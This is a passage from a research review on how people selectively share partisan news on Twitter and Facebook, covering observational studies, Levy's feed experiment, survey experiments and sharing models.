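An average near 0.5 can also mean a feed of centrist outlets, with little from either side. Garimella and colleagues checked for this by redefining gatekeepers as people whose feeds covered a wide range of leanings but whose posts covered a narrow one, and the results were almost identical. They couldn't tell whether gatekeepers were open-minded readers or "sentinels" who follow the other side to attack it.

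Garimella and colleagues use the phrase "price of bipartisanship" for the disadvantage of people who posted from both sides. Compared with them, partisans held more central positions in the network of politically active users, as measured by PageRank, which gives an account a high score when other high-scoring accounts follow it. More of the partisans' tweets also received at least one retweet or favourite, although that difference was smaller. Partisans did not consistently have more followers on Twitter as a whole, so their advantage was among people who already cared about politics. Gatekeepers were more central than the average user but less central than partisans. These findings are correlations, so posting from one side may win attention, or people who already have an attentive political audience may be more inclined to post that way.

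### Why the average account looks moderate

Shore, Baek and Dellarocas (2018), in *Network Structure and Patterns of Information Diversity on Twitter*, found that the average account posted links to more moderate sites than the ones in its feed, which sounds like the opposite conclusion. They used nearly every tweet with a link from 300 hours in September 2009, and kept the 215,174 accounts that had both received and posted links to any of 119 large news sites. They took each site's slant from a survey of its American visitors.

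Shore and colleagues fitted a line that predicts the slant of an account's posts from the slant of its feed. The slope would be 1 if people passed on a random sample of what they received, and above 1 if partisans favoured their own side. It was 0.67 to 0.72, so an account whose feed was one unit further right tended to post links about 0.7 units further right. A smaller check with data from 2017 gave slopes of 0.59 and 0.75.

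That result is a weak guide to individuals, because the feed's slant explained only about 16% of the variation in what accounts posted. Posts were also more spread out than feeds, with a standard deviation of 0.39 against 0.23. Among accounts with mildly liberal feeds, 47% posted links that were also mildly liberal on average, 30% posted near the centre, 16% posted further to the left, and the rest posted conservative links. The median account had posted only one link, so its average is unreliable. The slope may also be too low, because users didn't see everything in their feeds, and that kind of error in measuring exposure flattens a slope.

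Shore and colleagues found a different pattern among accounts that had many followers and posted many news links. Under their strictest definition of this group, the 1,956 accounts in the top 5% on both counts, the slope rose to 1.17. These accounts posted links to more extreme sites than they received, as selective sharing would predict. Across the whole population, accounts with more varied feeds also had a modestly steeper slope.

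Garimella and colleagues studied people much closer to this core. Their data included only users who tweeted about a divisive issue at least five times in a week or repeatedly retweeted candidates, whereas Shore and colleagues required only one link. The two findings are also statistically compatible, because feeds and posts can be closely correlated among political users even if the average user of any kind posts links that are slightly more moderate than those she receives.

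A few busy accounts can also supply most of what people read. Suppose 95 ordinary accounts each post one link to 20 followers, and five partisan accounts each post 20 links to 200 followers. The ordinary accounts deliver 1,900 links and the partisan accounts 20,000. The typical account is moderate, but more than 90% of the links followers receive come from partisans. The imbalance on Twitter in 2009 was similar but smaller. About 80% of follows were between two accounts outside the core, but those follows carried only a third of the tweets people received. A recommender that gave every share equal weight would also learn mostly from the busiest sharers.

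### Retweets of politicians, pundits and news outlets

People on Twitter share posts by politicians and commentators as well as links to news sites. Wojcieszak, Casas and colleagues (2022), in *Most users do not follow political elites on Twitter*, tracked a random sample of 1.4 million users from 2016 to 2019 and recorded whether they followed or shared posts from any of 2,624 American politicians, pundits and news organisations. About 60% followed none of them. The analysis of sharing covers the politically engaged minority of 115,589 liberals and 35,474 conservatives.

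Of the partisan accounts these users followed, about nine in ten were on their own side. The users shared 13 tweets from their own side for each tweet from the other. Liberals and conservatives followed accounts on their own side in nearly the same proportions, but liberals shared about 10 tweets from their own side for each one from the other, while conservatives shared about 20.

If we use the accounts people followed as a stand-in for the tweets they saw, k is roughly 1.2 for liberals and 2.6 for conservatives. Most of the 13 to 1 ratio would then come from whom people followed rather than what they chose to share. This estimate is rough because some accounts tweet far more than others, and users can see tweets from accounts they don't follow. Wojcieszak and colleagues had no record of which tweets appeared on users' screens. They also inferred each user's ideology from the accounts that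 user followed, so the finding that liberals followed liberals is partly a result of the method.

Their model gives some support for a difference between the sides. Liberals were 39% less likely than conservatives to share from their own side, even when the model accounted for how many opposing accounts each user followed.

People sometimes share a post to criticise it. Users added a comment to about a third of the tweets they shared from the other side, compared with less than a tenth of those from their own side. Roughly a fifth to a quarter of all shares from the other side carried a negative comment. Leaving out shares with negative comments raises the ratio of own-side to other-side shares to about 13 to 1 for liberals and 24 to 1 for conservatives. A recommender that treats every share as approval might show users more posts like the ones they criticised.

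### Differences between liberals and conservatives

Conservatives were more selective in the Twitter data from 2016 to 2019, and perhaps in the fact-check data from 2012, but An and colleagues found liberals more one-sided on Facebook in 2010. *Liberals and conservatives share information differently on social media* (Chang, Druckman and colleagues, 2025) covers the longest period, with about 1.3 million tweets by members of Congress between 2009 and 2019 and over 10 million retweets of them. Chang and colleagues judged users' politics by the news sites in the users' earlier tweets, which avoids the circularity of using the accounts those users followed.

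Tweets by Democrats in Congress drew mostly liberal retweeters, while tweets by Republicans drew a much more mixed group. Chang and colleagues take this as a sign that liberals share across party lines more than conservatives do. But liberals outnumbered conservatives on Twitter, which would produce a similar difference even if both groups were equally selective. For example, if 330 liberals and 100 conservatives each retweeted ten posts from their own party and one from the other, Republicans would get 1,000 retweets from conservatives and 330 from liberals, so a quarter would come from the other side. Democrats would get 3,300 from liberals and 100 from conservatives, so only 3% would.

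Comparisons of individual users avoid that problem. Chang and colleagues found that, among people who had retweeted members of Congress at least 21 times, liberals covered 19% more policy topics than conservatives. Conservatives were more likely to share a Democrat's tweet if it covered a subject Republicans emphasise, such as defence. The range of topics is separate from k, though, because a user can share tweets on all 20 topics and take them all from one party.

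Liberals also retweeted more toxic posts, meaning rude or disrespectful ones, from members of both parties. Their shares of Republican tweets may therefore include a good deal of outrage. Chang and colleagues treat a retweet as a sign that a message spread, not that the user agreed with it.

They also acknowledge that they can't separate engagement from exposure, because view counts became available only after they had collected their data. Twitter's ranking may have shown some politicians' tweets more widely than others', and a user who never retweets Democrats may rarely see their tweets. *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* describes Facebook's URL dataset, which gives the number of views, clicks and shares for each link and divides American users into five groups from most liberal to most conservative. Dividing shares by views for congenial and uncongenial links would give a k for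 each group, though not for any one person. Experiments can go further by changing what people see and then recording what they share, as the economist Ro'ee Levy did with Facebook users in 2018.

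## Experiments that set what people see and record what they share

Randomly changing people's feeds shows what they would share from a different mix of news, but researchers need access to real accounts. An easier method is to show everyone the same headlines in an online survey and ask which they would share.

### Offering news outlets to Facebook users

Levy (2020), in *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization*, changed the news in people's own Facebook feeds. In February and March 2018, Levy recruited 37,494 American adults through Facebook ads and randomly divided them into three groups at the end of a survey. One group was offered four liberal outlets to follow on Facebook, usually *HuffPost*, MSNBC, *The New York Times* and *Slate*. Another was offered four conservative outlets, usually Fox News, *National Review*, *The Wall Street Journal* and *The Washington Times*. The control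 group got no offer. Levy replaced any outlet that a participant already followed. Participants could accept by clicking Facebook's usual "Like Page" button, and Levy didn't pay them to do so.

Of the people offered outlets congenial to their politics, 59% accepted at least one, compared with 48% of those offered uncongenial outlets. Levy did not intervene after that. Facebook's ranking determined which of the outlets' posts appeared in the feed, and people chose what to open and share.

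Most participants let Levy see what they posted. A smaller group of computer users also installed a browser extension that recorded the posts on their screens and the news sites they visited. The table covers the two weeks after the offer and counts only the outlets that Levy offered each person or, for the control group, could have offered. The sharing figures come from 33,532 people and appear in Levy's *Online Appendix*, while the others come from 1,648 people with the extension.

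| Average per person over two weeks | Congenial outlets | Uncongenial outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Posts seen, control group | 22.6 | 2.8 |
| Extra posts seen after an offer | 64 | 31 |
| Visits to the outlets' sites, control group | 13.2 | 1.7 |
| Extra visits after an offer | 2.7 (up 21%) | 1.3 (up 79%) |
| Posts shared, control group | 0.69 | 0.08 |
| Extra posts shared after an offer | 0.37 (up 53%) | 0.08 (up 105%) |

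People who received more opposing news passed some of it on. Over two weeks, their shares from opposing outlets doubled from about eight to 16 per 100 people. Some may have shared these posts to attack them, but sharing also rose significantly when Levy counted only posts shared without a comment.

In absolute terms, a congenial offer added more than four times as many shares as an uncongenial one. The percentage increase for uncongenial outlets is misleadingly large because people had shared almost nothing from them before.

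Even so, an uncongenial offer made people's sharing less one-sided. The control group shared almost nine posts from congenial outlets for every one from uncongenial outlets. Among people who got the offer, the ratio was about four to one, if the offer didn't change how much congenial news they shared.

Sharing changed less than the feed did. Levy compared the average slant of all the news seen, visited and shared by people who got the conservative offer and people who got the liberal one. The difference between the two groups was 36% as large as the usual gap between conservatives and liberals for the news in their feeds, 14% for the sites they visited, and about 11% for the posts they shared.

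The effects on political views were smaller still. The offers had no measurable effect on opinions about issues and politicians, but people who received an uncongenial offer became slightly less hostile to the other party than people who received a congenial offer.

### How selective people were with the extra posts

Dividing the extra shares by the extra posts gives a share rate for the news that Levy's offers added. Comparing the two rates gives k. The table shows this calculation for two samples, along with the control group's ordinary share rates.

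| | Congenial shares per 1,000 posts seen | Uncongenial shares per 1,000 posts seen | k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra posts, with shares from the 33,532 people | 5.7 | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| Extra posts, with shares from the 1,648 people | 10.1 | 9.1 | 1.1 |
| All posts seen by the control group | 37 | 39 | 0.95 |

The estimate of 2.1 uses the better data on sharing, but its exposure data come from a much smaller group. People in that group were also more likely to accept an offer (76%, compared with 53% of all participants). The estimate of 1.1 uses the same people for both, but they shared so few posts that k could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 4.

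The share rates themselves are unreliable. The extension recorded only what people saw on a computer, while the sharing data also include posts from phones and links to articles that people found outside Facebook. This mismatch affects both rates, so it matters less for k, unless people saw a very different mix of news on phones or outside Facebook.

Surprisingly, exposure could explain all of the skew in what the control group shared. Its members shared 7.6 posts from congenial outlets for each one from uncongenial outlets, and they had seen eight for each one. However, more than half of these posts had reached them through friends. A liberal's friends may pass on the occasional *Wall Street Journal* article that liberals like, and she may then share it as readily as anything else. Levy's offers mostly brought posts directly from the outlets' pages, unfiltered by friends. That may be why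 k is higher for the extra posts, though the difference could also be due to chance.

People opened the extra posts about equally often whichever side they came from. Each 1,000 extra posts led to about 43 extra visits to the outlets' sites, whether people had been offered congenial or uncongenial outlets. Some of these visits didn't come through Facebook, but Levy also found that people were as likely to click a link from a newly followed outlet as one from any other news outlet in the same position in the feed. If the k of 2.1 is right, people were selective about what they shared but not about what they opened.

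These estimates of k may be too low for two reasons. First, about half of the people who received an uncongenial offer turned it down and so saw few extra posts. Second, the results mainly describe those who accepted, who were slightly more open to new ideas and may have been more willing to share opposing news.

The other reason is that Levy classified posts by outlet, which can hide selective sharing, as the data from Argentina's 2019 elections showed. The articles people shared from uncongenial outlets were often not very uncongenial. Levy found political terms in 68% of the posts that liberals shared from the liberal outlets they had accepted, but in only 41% of those that conservatives shared from liberal outlets. Conservatives often shared *HuffPost* articles from sections such as parenting, which liberals rarely did. Liberals were more likely than conservatives to share articles about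 Robert Mueller, who was investigating Donald Trump's campaign, even when the articles came from conservative outlets.

Levy also read some of the shared posts. They included columns by moderate writers, reports on bipartisan subjects such as a bill against sex trafficking, and articles on issues where the sharer seemed to disagree with their party, such as gun control. Negative comments were less common than Levy had expected.

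More opposing news could also increase congenial sharing indirectly, if it prompts strong partisans to look for like-minded content. A panel survey by Weeks and colleagues suggested that it does, but the survey didn't control what people saw, so some other difference between them could explain the pattern. Levy's experiment allows a rough check. People with an uncongenial offer visited congenial sites about as often as the control group did, so there was no sign of extra searching. They shared 1.3 times as many posts from congenial outlets as the control group, but the uncertainty ranges from a small fall to almost a doubling, so the data don't rule out extra sharing. Levy's data also cover partisans of all strengths, whereas Weeks and colleagues found the pattern among stronger ones.

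### Why people saw fewer of the opposing posts

An uncongenial offer added only about half as many posts to the feed as a congenial one. To explain the gap, Levy treated the number of posts a person saw from an outlet as the product of three things:

posts seen = subscription × the outlet's share of the feed × total posts seen

Subscription is 1 if the person follows the outlet and 0 if not. Among people who follow the outlet, its share of the feed depends mainly on Facebook's ranking. The total number of posts in the feed depends on how much the person uses Facebook. Levy took the averages of these three factors for people offered uncongenial outlets, replaced them one at a time with the averages for people offered congenial outlets, and calculated how many more posts from the offered outlets the first group would have seen.

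Ranking made the biggest difference. When people followed an uncongenial outlet, its posts took up a smaller share of their feed than a congenial outlet's posts would have. People also followed fewer uncongenial outlets than congenial ones. They seemed to use Facebook less after being offered uncongenial outlets, but this result was only marginally significant.

The result held when Levy left out likely ads and people who had unfollowed the outlets. It was smaller, but still substantial, when the sample was weighted to resemble the American population. Liberals seemed to account for most of the ranking effect, although the sample was too small to be sure. Levy found no sign that Facebook chose different articles from the same outlet for liberals and conservatives.

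People with a congenial offer already saw 106% more posts from the offered outlets than the other group in the first week. The gap was about 140% in the second week, and the part due to ranking grew slightly. Levy suggests that Facebook was learning from people's behaviour. It may have learned quickly from their reactions to the first few posts, or used data it already had about them, such as the other pages they followed. Levy doesn't claim that Facebook deliberately ranked posts by political agreement.

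These results differ from those of Bakshy and colleagues, who found that ranking removed only a little opposing news from what friends had shared in 2014–2015. Levy studied pages that people had just followed because of a random offer. In the control group, feeds were no more one-sided than the outlets people followed. Levy argues that people who follow an opposing outlet without being prompted are unusually interested in it, so Facebook has less reason to rank its posts low. Ranking may therefore matter most when someone tries to broaden a one-sided feed.

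### Showing everyone the same headlines

In a survey experiment, the researcher decides what people see. If everyone sees equal numbers of congenial and uncongenial headlines, k is the number of congenial headlines they would share divided by the number of uncongenial headlines they would share.

Pennycook, Epstein and colleagues (2021), in *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online*, showed 36 political headlines from social media to about 1,000 Americans recruited on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Half were true and half were false, and each half contained equal numbers of headlines favouring each party. The study randomly assigned participants either to judge whether each headline was accurate or to say whether they would consider sharing it.

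| Difference in percentage points | Rated accurate | Would consider sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Congenial headlines compared with uncongenial ones | 10.1 | 19.3 |
| True headlines compared with false ones | 55.9 | 5.9 |

Participants could usually tell true headlines from false ones, but whether a headline was true had little effect on their willingness to share it. Whether it fit their politics mattered much more. Sharing a story is therefore poor evidence that someone believes it. For example, 51% of Republicans would have considered sharing a false headline about the arrest of 500 "migrant caravaners" with suicide vests, although only 16% thought it was accurate.

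Pennycook and colleagues report that participants would have considered sharing 37.4% of false headlines that favoured their own side. If politics made the same difference to false headlines as to all headlines, the figure for false headlines that favoured the other side was about 18%, which is still substantial and gives a k of about 2.

*Moralization and extremism robustly amplify myside sharing* (Marie, Altay and Strickland, 2023) reports 12 American online experiments with 6,989 people, using stories about issues such as gun control, abortion and immigration. These people also preferred to share congenial stories, whether true or false, and the preference was stronger on issues that they considered morally important or held extreme views about. Marie and colleagues measured this preference on a standardised scale that can't be converted to k. In two experiments from October 2021, Democrats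 favoured their own side more than Republicans did. The Twitter data from 2016 to 2019 suggest the opposite, though the experiments weren't designed to compare the parties.

Few experiments measure both what people choose to read and what they choose to share. *Issues, involvement, and influence* (Johnson, Neo and colleagues, 2020) measured both among Dutch Facebook users, using opinionated news on three political issues. The users favoured their own side much more consistently when sharing than when choosing what to read, although this varied by issue. In Levy's US study, people opened the extra posts from both sides equally often but may have shared those from their own side more. In both countries, people's shares may therefore make their reading look more one-sided than it is.

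Sharing congenial news also predicted participants' political polarization and participation better than selecting it did. Sharing may affect people's politics, or people who are already more polarized and active may share more congenial news.

### Stated intentions and real shares

Saying in a survey that you would share an article takes no effort and has no audience. Mosleh, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Self-reported willingness to share political news articles in online surveys*, tested whether such answers still reflect actual sharing. They took headlines from two earlier surveys with a combined 993 participants and searched for tweets from January 2016 to March 2019 that contained the same words. For the 68 headlines they found, the proportion of participants willing to share a headline correlated at about 0.45 with the logarithm of its number of shares on Twitter. An increase of 17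 percentage points in willingness went with about ten times as many shares.

This supports using surveys to predict which headlines will spread, but it doesn't test k. The total for each headline combines shares from people on both sides, so the correlation could be high even if the survey got each side's preferences wrong. Mosleh and colleagues also couldn't tell whether the people who said they would share a headline had done so.

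People say they would share much more than they actually do. Marie and Petersen (2025), in *Motivations to connect with like-minded audiences increase partisan sharing on social media*, matched a survey of 1,308 American partisans to their Twitter posts up to early 2019, and 77% had shared no links from the political news sites on their list. In the survey by Pennycook and colleagues, people said they would consider sharing more than a third of the false headlines that suited their politics.

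This kind of exaggeration can hide selective sharing. Suppose a woman shares 4% of congenial stories and 1% of uncongenial ones, so k is 4. If she overstates both rates by 20 percentage points in a survey, her stated rates are 24% and 21%, and k appears to be only 1.1. k can also appear too high if people use the survey to cheer for their own side by choosing headlines they wouldn't post under their own name.

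People's answers also depend on whom they imagine sharing with. In two experiments by Marie and colleagues, people asked to imagine sharing with political opponents favoured congenial stories slightly less than those who imagined a like-minded audience did. In two later experiments, with 1,735 and 1,637 participants, Marie and Petersen also found that a like-minded audience made people more willing to share congenial headlines. A survey that doesn't mention an audience could therefore underestimate k for someone whose followers mostly agree with her.

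Together, the experiments support a k of roughly 1 to 2 for American news. Levy's estimates for extra posts are 1.1 and 2.1 by outlet, and Pennycook and colleagues' headlines give about 2. The range is uncertain, and k could well be higher for individual articles on morally charged issues. The 2012 fact-checks gave 7 and 11, well above this range.

Even if k is only 2, a person whose feed is balanced would pass on two congenial stories for each uncongenial one. If she saw eight congenial stories for each uncongenial one, as Levy's control group did, she would pass on 16 for each uncongenial one she shared.

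## Why people share one side, and what their followers receive

Other people see what someone shares, so sharing can serve purposes that reading doesn't, such as winning approval or changing minds. These purposes help explain why the stories people share can be more one-sided than the stories they read, and they affect which stories reach other people.

### Sharing in front of an audience

People who think their followers agree with them share news more one-sidedly. Marie and Petersen asked the American partisans in their Twitter survey about their followers' politics, and compared the answers with the links each person had posted up to early 2019. For each standard deviation increase in how like-minded followers were said to be, people shared 47% more links from news sites on their own side and 26% fewer from sites on the other side, so the ratio between the two was roughly twice as high.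 People who said their followers were mostly opponents showed no preference for their own side. These figures leave out sites known for false news, where the pattern was less clear.

Part of the difference could come from exposure. People with like-minded followers probably also follow like-minded accounts, so they see more congenial stories. Marie and Petersen's experiments avoid this problem by showing everyone the same headlines. In the first, from February 2023, participants imagined posting in a hobby-related Facebook group whose members were mostly Democrats or mostly Republicans. They were 0.29 standard deviations more willing to share congenial headlines with a group on their own side than with a group of opponents. For uncongenial headlines, the audience made no clear difference on average (0.03).

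People facing opponents therefore kept some congenial stories to themselves, but they didn't try to please the group with stories that suited its politics. The effect may be weaker on real social media, because participants were told that the group praised people who agreed with it and could be mean to those who didn't, and few real audiences are so predictable. Still, some Twitter users may have learned from experience to expect similar reactions, given the "price of bipartisanship" that Garimella and colleagues described.

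People also prefer an audience that agrees with them outside politics. Baek, Hyon and colleagues (2025), in *Perceived community alignment increases information sharing*, asked 100 people to rate news articles. Participants were more willing to share an article if they expected people in their social circle to see it as they did. This held after the researchers accounted for how interesting and how positive participants thought their friends would find it. In a follow-up experiment with 300 people, participants were more willing to share an article with a Facebook group when the researchers described its members as similar to them.

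People may choose news differently when others can see their choices. Coppini, Duncan and colleagues (2017), in *When the whole world is watching*, had 192 college students choose news either in public or in private. Students who chose in public were more concerned with expressing their identity and managing what others thought of them. Conservatives chose more along political lines in public, while liberals did so more in private. That would fit the Twitter data from 2016 to 2019, in which conservatives shared more selectively than liberals, but the support is weak because dividing 192 students by politics and by condition leaves an average of 48 in each group.

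### Persuasion, loyalty and reputation

Having an audience may give people several reasons to share. In *Curtailing False News, Amplifying Truth*, Guriev, Henry and colleagues (2023) modeled three of them and estimated how much each matters.

In the model, a person called the sender decides whether to pass a political tweet on to her followers. Nobody knows for sure whether current conditions call for Republican or Democratic action, such as voting for or donating to one of the parties. Some people are "informed", which means that they can tell whether any tweet is true. The sender's gain from sharing is

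V = ξ + μₚ(2π − 1)(E[a] − ½) + μₛ(2π − 1)(E[R] − ½) + μᵣ(E[I] − q)

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ξ | The tweet's appeal apart from these motives, such as its entertainment value |
| π | The sender's politics: 1 for a Republican and 0 for a Democrat, so 2π − 1 is 1 or −1 |
| E[a] | How far the sender expects followers to favour Republican action after seeing the tweet, from 0 to 1 |
| E[R] | How likely she expects followers to think it that she is a Republican |
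| E[I] | How likely she expects followers to think it that she is informed |
| q | The proportion of people who are informed |
| μₚ, μₛ, μᵣ | The weights she gives to persuasion, signalling and reputation |

Persuasion means moving followers towards the sender's own view. Suppose a Democrat expects a tweet to move her followers from 0.5 to 0.4 on the action scale. For her, 2π − 1 is −1, so the persuasion term is μₚ × −1 × −0.1, a gain of 0.1μₚ. Signalling means showing followers which side the sender is on. The reputation term is positive when sharing makes the sender look better informed than the average person.

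Persuasion and signalling both lead people to share congenial tweets, so a preference for congenial tweets can't show which motive is stronger. But the two motives have different effects when people think a tweet may be false. False tweets persuade fewer people because informed followers ignore them. They are also stronger signals of loyalty, because sharing them risks the sender's reputation, and only a committed partisan would take that risk. Believing a tweet should therefore strengthen the preference for congenial tweets if persuasion matters more, and weaken it if signalling matters more.

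Guriev and colleagues tested this during the 2022 midterm elections with 3,501 American Twitter users from a paid survey panel. Each participant saw four political tweets. Two were true, about student debt relief and school bathrooms in Florida, and two were false, about tax inspectors and a Supreme Court ban on condoms. Participants could choose one tweet to share on their own account, or none. They also estimated the probability that each tweet was true and rated which party it favoured. The researchers then estimated the gain from sharing as

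V = α₀ + α₁ν + α₂A + α₃νA

where ν is the participant's estimate that the tweet is true, from 0 to 1, and A is how well it fits her politics, from −2 to 2. The constant α₀ is different for each tweet and covers its general appeal.

For participants who went straight to the sharing decision, α₁ was 1.04, α₂ was 0.27 and α₃ was 0.93. Suppose one of them is choosing between two tweets that are identical except that one fits her politics better by one point. If she is certain that both are true, she is e^(0.27 + 0.93), or about 3.3, times as likely to choose the better fit as the other tweet. If she is certain that both are false, she is e^0.27, or about 1.3, times as likely. These ratios can't be used as values of k, because participants could pick only one tweet, but they show that belief makes people much more selective.

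Guriev and colleagues conclude that persuasion matters more than signalling. A simpler explanation for the same pattern is that people enjoy good news about their own side more when they believe it, even if nobody is watching. The conclusion also seems to conflict with Marie and Petersen's experiments. Someone who wanted to change minds would gain more from sharing congenial stories with opponents than with allies, yet participants were less willing to share them with opponents. The two results are compatible if people mostly want to get their allies to act, for instance by voting or donating, or if they think opponents won't listen.

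Most people who chose a tweet to share in the experiment didn't post it. Of those who went straight to the decision, 57.7% chose a tweet to share, but only 11.3% completed the steps to post it. The estimates are based on the initial choice, whether or not the person posted the tweet.

The other participants had an extra step before or during the sharing decision. The table shows how each step changed the proportion who chose a false or a true tweet.

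| Extra step | Chose a false tweet | Chose a true tweet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | 29.7% |
| Confirm the choice with another click | 3.6 points lower | No clear change |
| Read a warning that false news is circulating | 11.5 points lower | 8.1 points higher |
| Get an offer of fact-checks for the two false tweets | 13.6 points lower | 7.8 points lower |
| Rate the truth and slant of all four tweets | 14.1 points lower | No clear change |

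The warning worked best overall, although it lowered how likely people thought the false tweets were to be true by only about five percentage points. In the model, it worked mainly by making people think more about their reputation. Offering fact-checks also did this, but it required more effort, which put some people off sharing anything.

The warning showed no sign of making sharing less one-sided. Among people who saw it, believing a tweet had about twice as much influence on the decision to share it as before (α₁ was 2.14). But for two tweets that a participant is certain are true, the same calculation gives a ratio of 3.5, close to the 3.3 without a warning. Both figures are imprecise. This suggests that people can become more careful about the truth while still choosing true stories that favour their own side.

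What people share may also depend on what they expect their followers to know. Guriev and colleagues used the model to simulate training that raises the proportion of informed people from 4% to 6%. In the simulation, sharing of false tweets fell by 6.6 percentage points and sharing of true ones rose by 13.1. Most of the change came from senders expecting a better-informed audience, and a small part from senders knowing more themselves. Nobody received this training in the experiment, so the figures depend on the model being accurate.

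### Sharing without opening

Many people share a story after seeing only its headline and summary. In *Sharing without clicking on news in social media* (2024), S. Shyam Sundar and colleagues analysed more than 35 million public Facebook posts with links from 2017 to 2020. About 75% of shares came from people who hadn't clicked on the link. That is about 80 billion shares, according to *Most Facebook News Links Are Unread by Users Sharing Them, Study Finds*, a news release from the New Jersey Institute of Technology.

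Some of these people may have read the article elsewhere, such as on the newspaper's own site. People were more likely to share political links without clicking on them when the links were extreme or matched their own views, and partisans did this more than politically neutral users. According to Penn State, where Sundar works, content from both ends of the political spectrum attracted more of these shares than neutral content did.

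This could explain how someone's sharing becomes more one-sided than her reading, as it may have been in Levy's experiment and among the Dutch Facebook users. Suppose a woman opens ten stories from each side and shares one from each. She also shares six stories without opening them, four from her own side and two from the other. She didn't open three-quarters of the stories she shared, as in the Facebook data. She read equally from both sides but shared five stories from her own side and three from the other.

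Sharing articles without opening them also complicates efforts to measure slant. Braghieri and colleagues trained their language model to judge articles, but most people who share an article may be reacting to its headline. A balanced article with a partisan headline could spread mostly on one side, and followers who don't open it either would see only the headline.

### Mockery, private messages and heavy sharers

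People share some stories to attack them. In the Twitter data from 2016 to 2019, a fifth to a quarter of shares of stories from the other side carried a negative comment. If k is 2 for all shares, leaving these out would raise it to between 2.5 and 2.7. But followers still see a mocked story, along with a reason to dismiss it. They could therefore see stories from both sides but only ever see one side treated as credible.

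Private messages are harder to study than public posts. *Everyday non-partisan fake news* reports that survey participants shared stories about everyday topics such as health, crime and education at an average rate of 14% on Facebook and 13% on Twitter, but 3% on WhatsApp, where people mostly send messages to individuals or groups. The stories didn't favour a party, so these figures don't show whether private sharing is more or less selective. Someone who sends a story to one friend doesn't have to worry about how hundreds of followers will react, so she may be freer to pass on something from the other side, but she can also pick the friend most likely to agree with it. The private choices in Coppini and colleagues' experiment don't show which effect is stronger, since a private message still has an audience.

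A small minority of people do most of the public sharing. In Marie and Petersen's Twitter data, more than three-quarters of people had posted no links to the listed political news sites. The average number of shares was 8.6, but the standard deviation was about 64 because a few people posted a great deal. Leaving out the top 1% of sharers weakened the link between like-minded followers and congenial sharing but didn't eliminate it. Each standard deviation increase in like-mindedness then went with 30% more congenial shares, instead of 47%.

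People who post about politics are more extreme and more politically active offline than those who don't, according to earlier research cited in *Curation Bubbles* (Green, McCabe and colleagues, 2025). The average k across people may therefore be lower than the k of the people who send most of the shares that followers receive.

### How sharers divide an outlet's readers

Selective sharing can build up as people pass stories along. Suppose a woman has a balanced feed, she and the followers who reshare her stories are all on the same side, and each has a k of 2. Her followers receive a mix of two to one, their followers receive four to one, and the next group receives eight to one. After n steps, the original ratio is multiplied by kⁿ. Real chains become less one-sided if people from the other side join in or add stories from elsewhere.

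Green and colleagues compare this process to the "two-step flow" that Lazarsfeld and other researchers described before social media, in which news travelled from newspapers and radio to opinion leaders and from them to everyone else. Opinion leaders used to be people their audience happened to know, but social media users can choose whom to follow, and the people they follow can send a story to thousands at once. Those people also share single stories, whereas newspaper readers had to buy the whole paper.

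Green and colleagues illustrate the result with three outlets, one left-leaning, one neutral and one right-leaning, and four readers, two on each side. When readers go to the outlets directly, each pair reads the outlet on its own side and all four read the neutral one. In a second case, the readers get their news from two "curators", people who choose what to pass on. Each curator serves one pair and sends it only stories that favour that pair's side, whichever outlet they come from. The neutral outlet still has readers from both sides, but no story reaches both. Each curator and their followers form a curation bubble.

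To look for such bubbles, Green and colleagues matched 1.6 million Twitter accounts to American voter records by name and location. They analysed about 370,000 political links from 718 websites that these people shared in 2017 and 2018. They also used Facebook's counts of views, clicks, reactions and shares for about 215,000 political links from 780 websites, from January 2017 to February 2021. They scored each link from −1 to 1 by the politics of the people who shared it. On Twitter, −1 meant that all of those people were Democrats. A website's score was the average of its links' scores.

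*The Wall Street Journal* had two different audiences on Twitter, although its overall score of −0.34, close to the average of −0.39, made it look fairly moderate. Among its widely shared stories, the ten with the most Republican audiences were mostly conservative opinion pieces. The ten with the most Democratic audiences were all news reports, with good news for Democrats or bad news for Republicans. A reader who got the paper through friends on one side might see almost none of the stories that readers on the other side saw.

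Chance alone would make some stories' audiences differ from the outlet's average, especially if few people shared them. Green and colleagues therefore calculated how far a story's score could differ by chance if all of an outlet's stories drew on the same audience. The range is

outlet's score ± 2.57 × (standard deviation of its shares / √number of times people shared the story)

By chance alone, 99% of stories would fall inside this range. *The New York Times* scored −0.59 on Twitter, with a standard deviation of 0.59. One editorial, which criticised a court decision on voter registration, had 75 shares, giving it a range of −0.76 to −0.41. It scored −0.72, so its audience could have been typical for the newspaper. Another editorial, which condemned the shooting of Steve Scalise, a Republican congressman, had 175 shares and a range of −0.70 to −0.47. It scored 0.25, so it clearly reached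 a different audience.

Green and colleagues widened the range by 0.1 on each side to exclude trivial differences. By this test, only 5% of *New York Times* stories had an unusual audience on Twitter. The proportion was much higher for outlets with scores near zero, such as the *New York Post* and the news site Mediaite. Outlets that appear moderate often do so because each side shares a different set of their stories.

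The calculation treats every share as independent, which isn't quite realistic. If one popular conservative happens to tweet a story, many conservatives may retweet it, and its audience will look unusual even if the story has no special appeal to them. To check whether the scores reflected the stories themselves, Green and colleagues asked graduate students and postdoctoral researchers to judge whether 1,000 stories would appeal more to Democrats or Republicans. These judgements correlated at 0.75 with the scores for individual stories and at 0.55 with the scores for outlets. The sample deliberately included more stories whose audience differed from their outlet's, so outlet scores would probably do better on a typical sample. But the 0.75 correlation is strong evidence that the two sides were choosing different content. It also suggests that mockery was not a major factor, since a story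 shared mainly to attack it would have spread on the side it didn't appeal to. The researchers had left out quote tweets, where most hostile sharing takes place.

Scoring links by story rather than by outlet also changes the measured leaning of what individual users share. Among people whom the voter data classed as unlikely to be Democrats, 28% shared links that leaned right on average when Green and colleagues scored the links by outlet, and 39% did when they scored the same links by story. Some of these people had been sharing right-leaning stories from outlets with mostly left-leaning audiences.

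Wanting to persuade others could encourage people to share stories from neutral or opposing outlets. Green and colleagues point out that a story that helps one's own side may be more convincing when it comes from such an outlet. People also seem willing to overlook the outlet when they share. In the experiments reported in *Hostile media perception affects news bias, but not news sharing intentions*, Americans rated the same neutral story as more biased when it appeared to come from an outlet on the other side, but they were about equally willing to share it.

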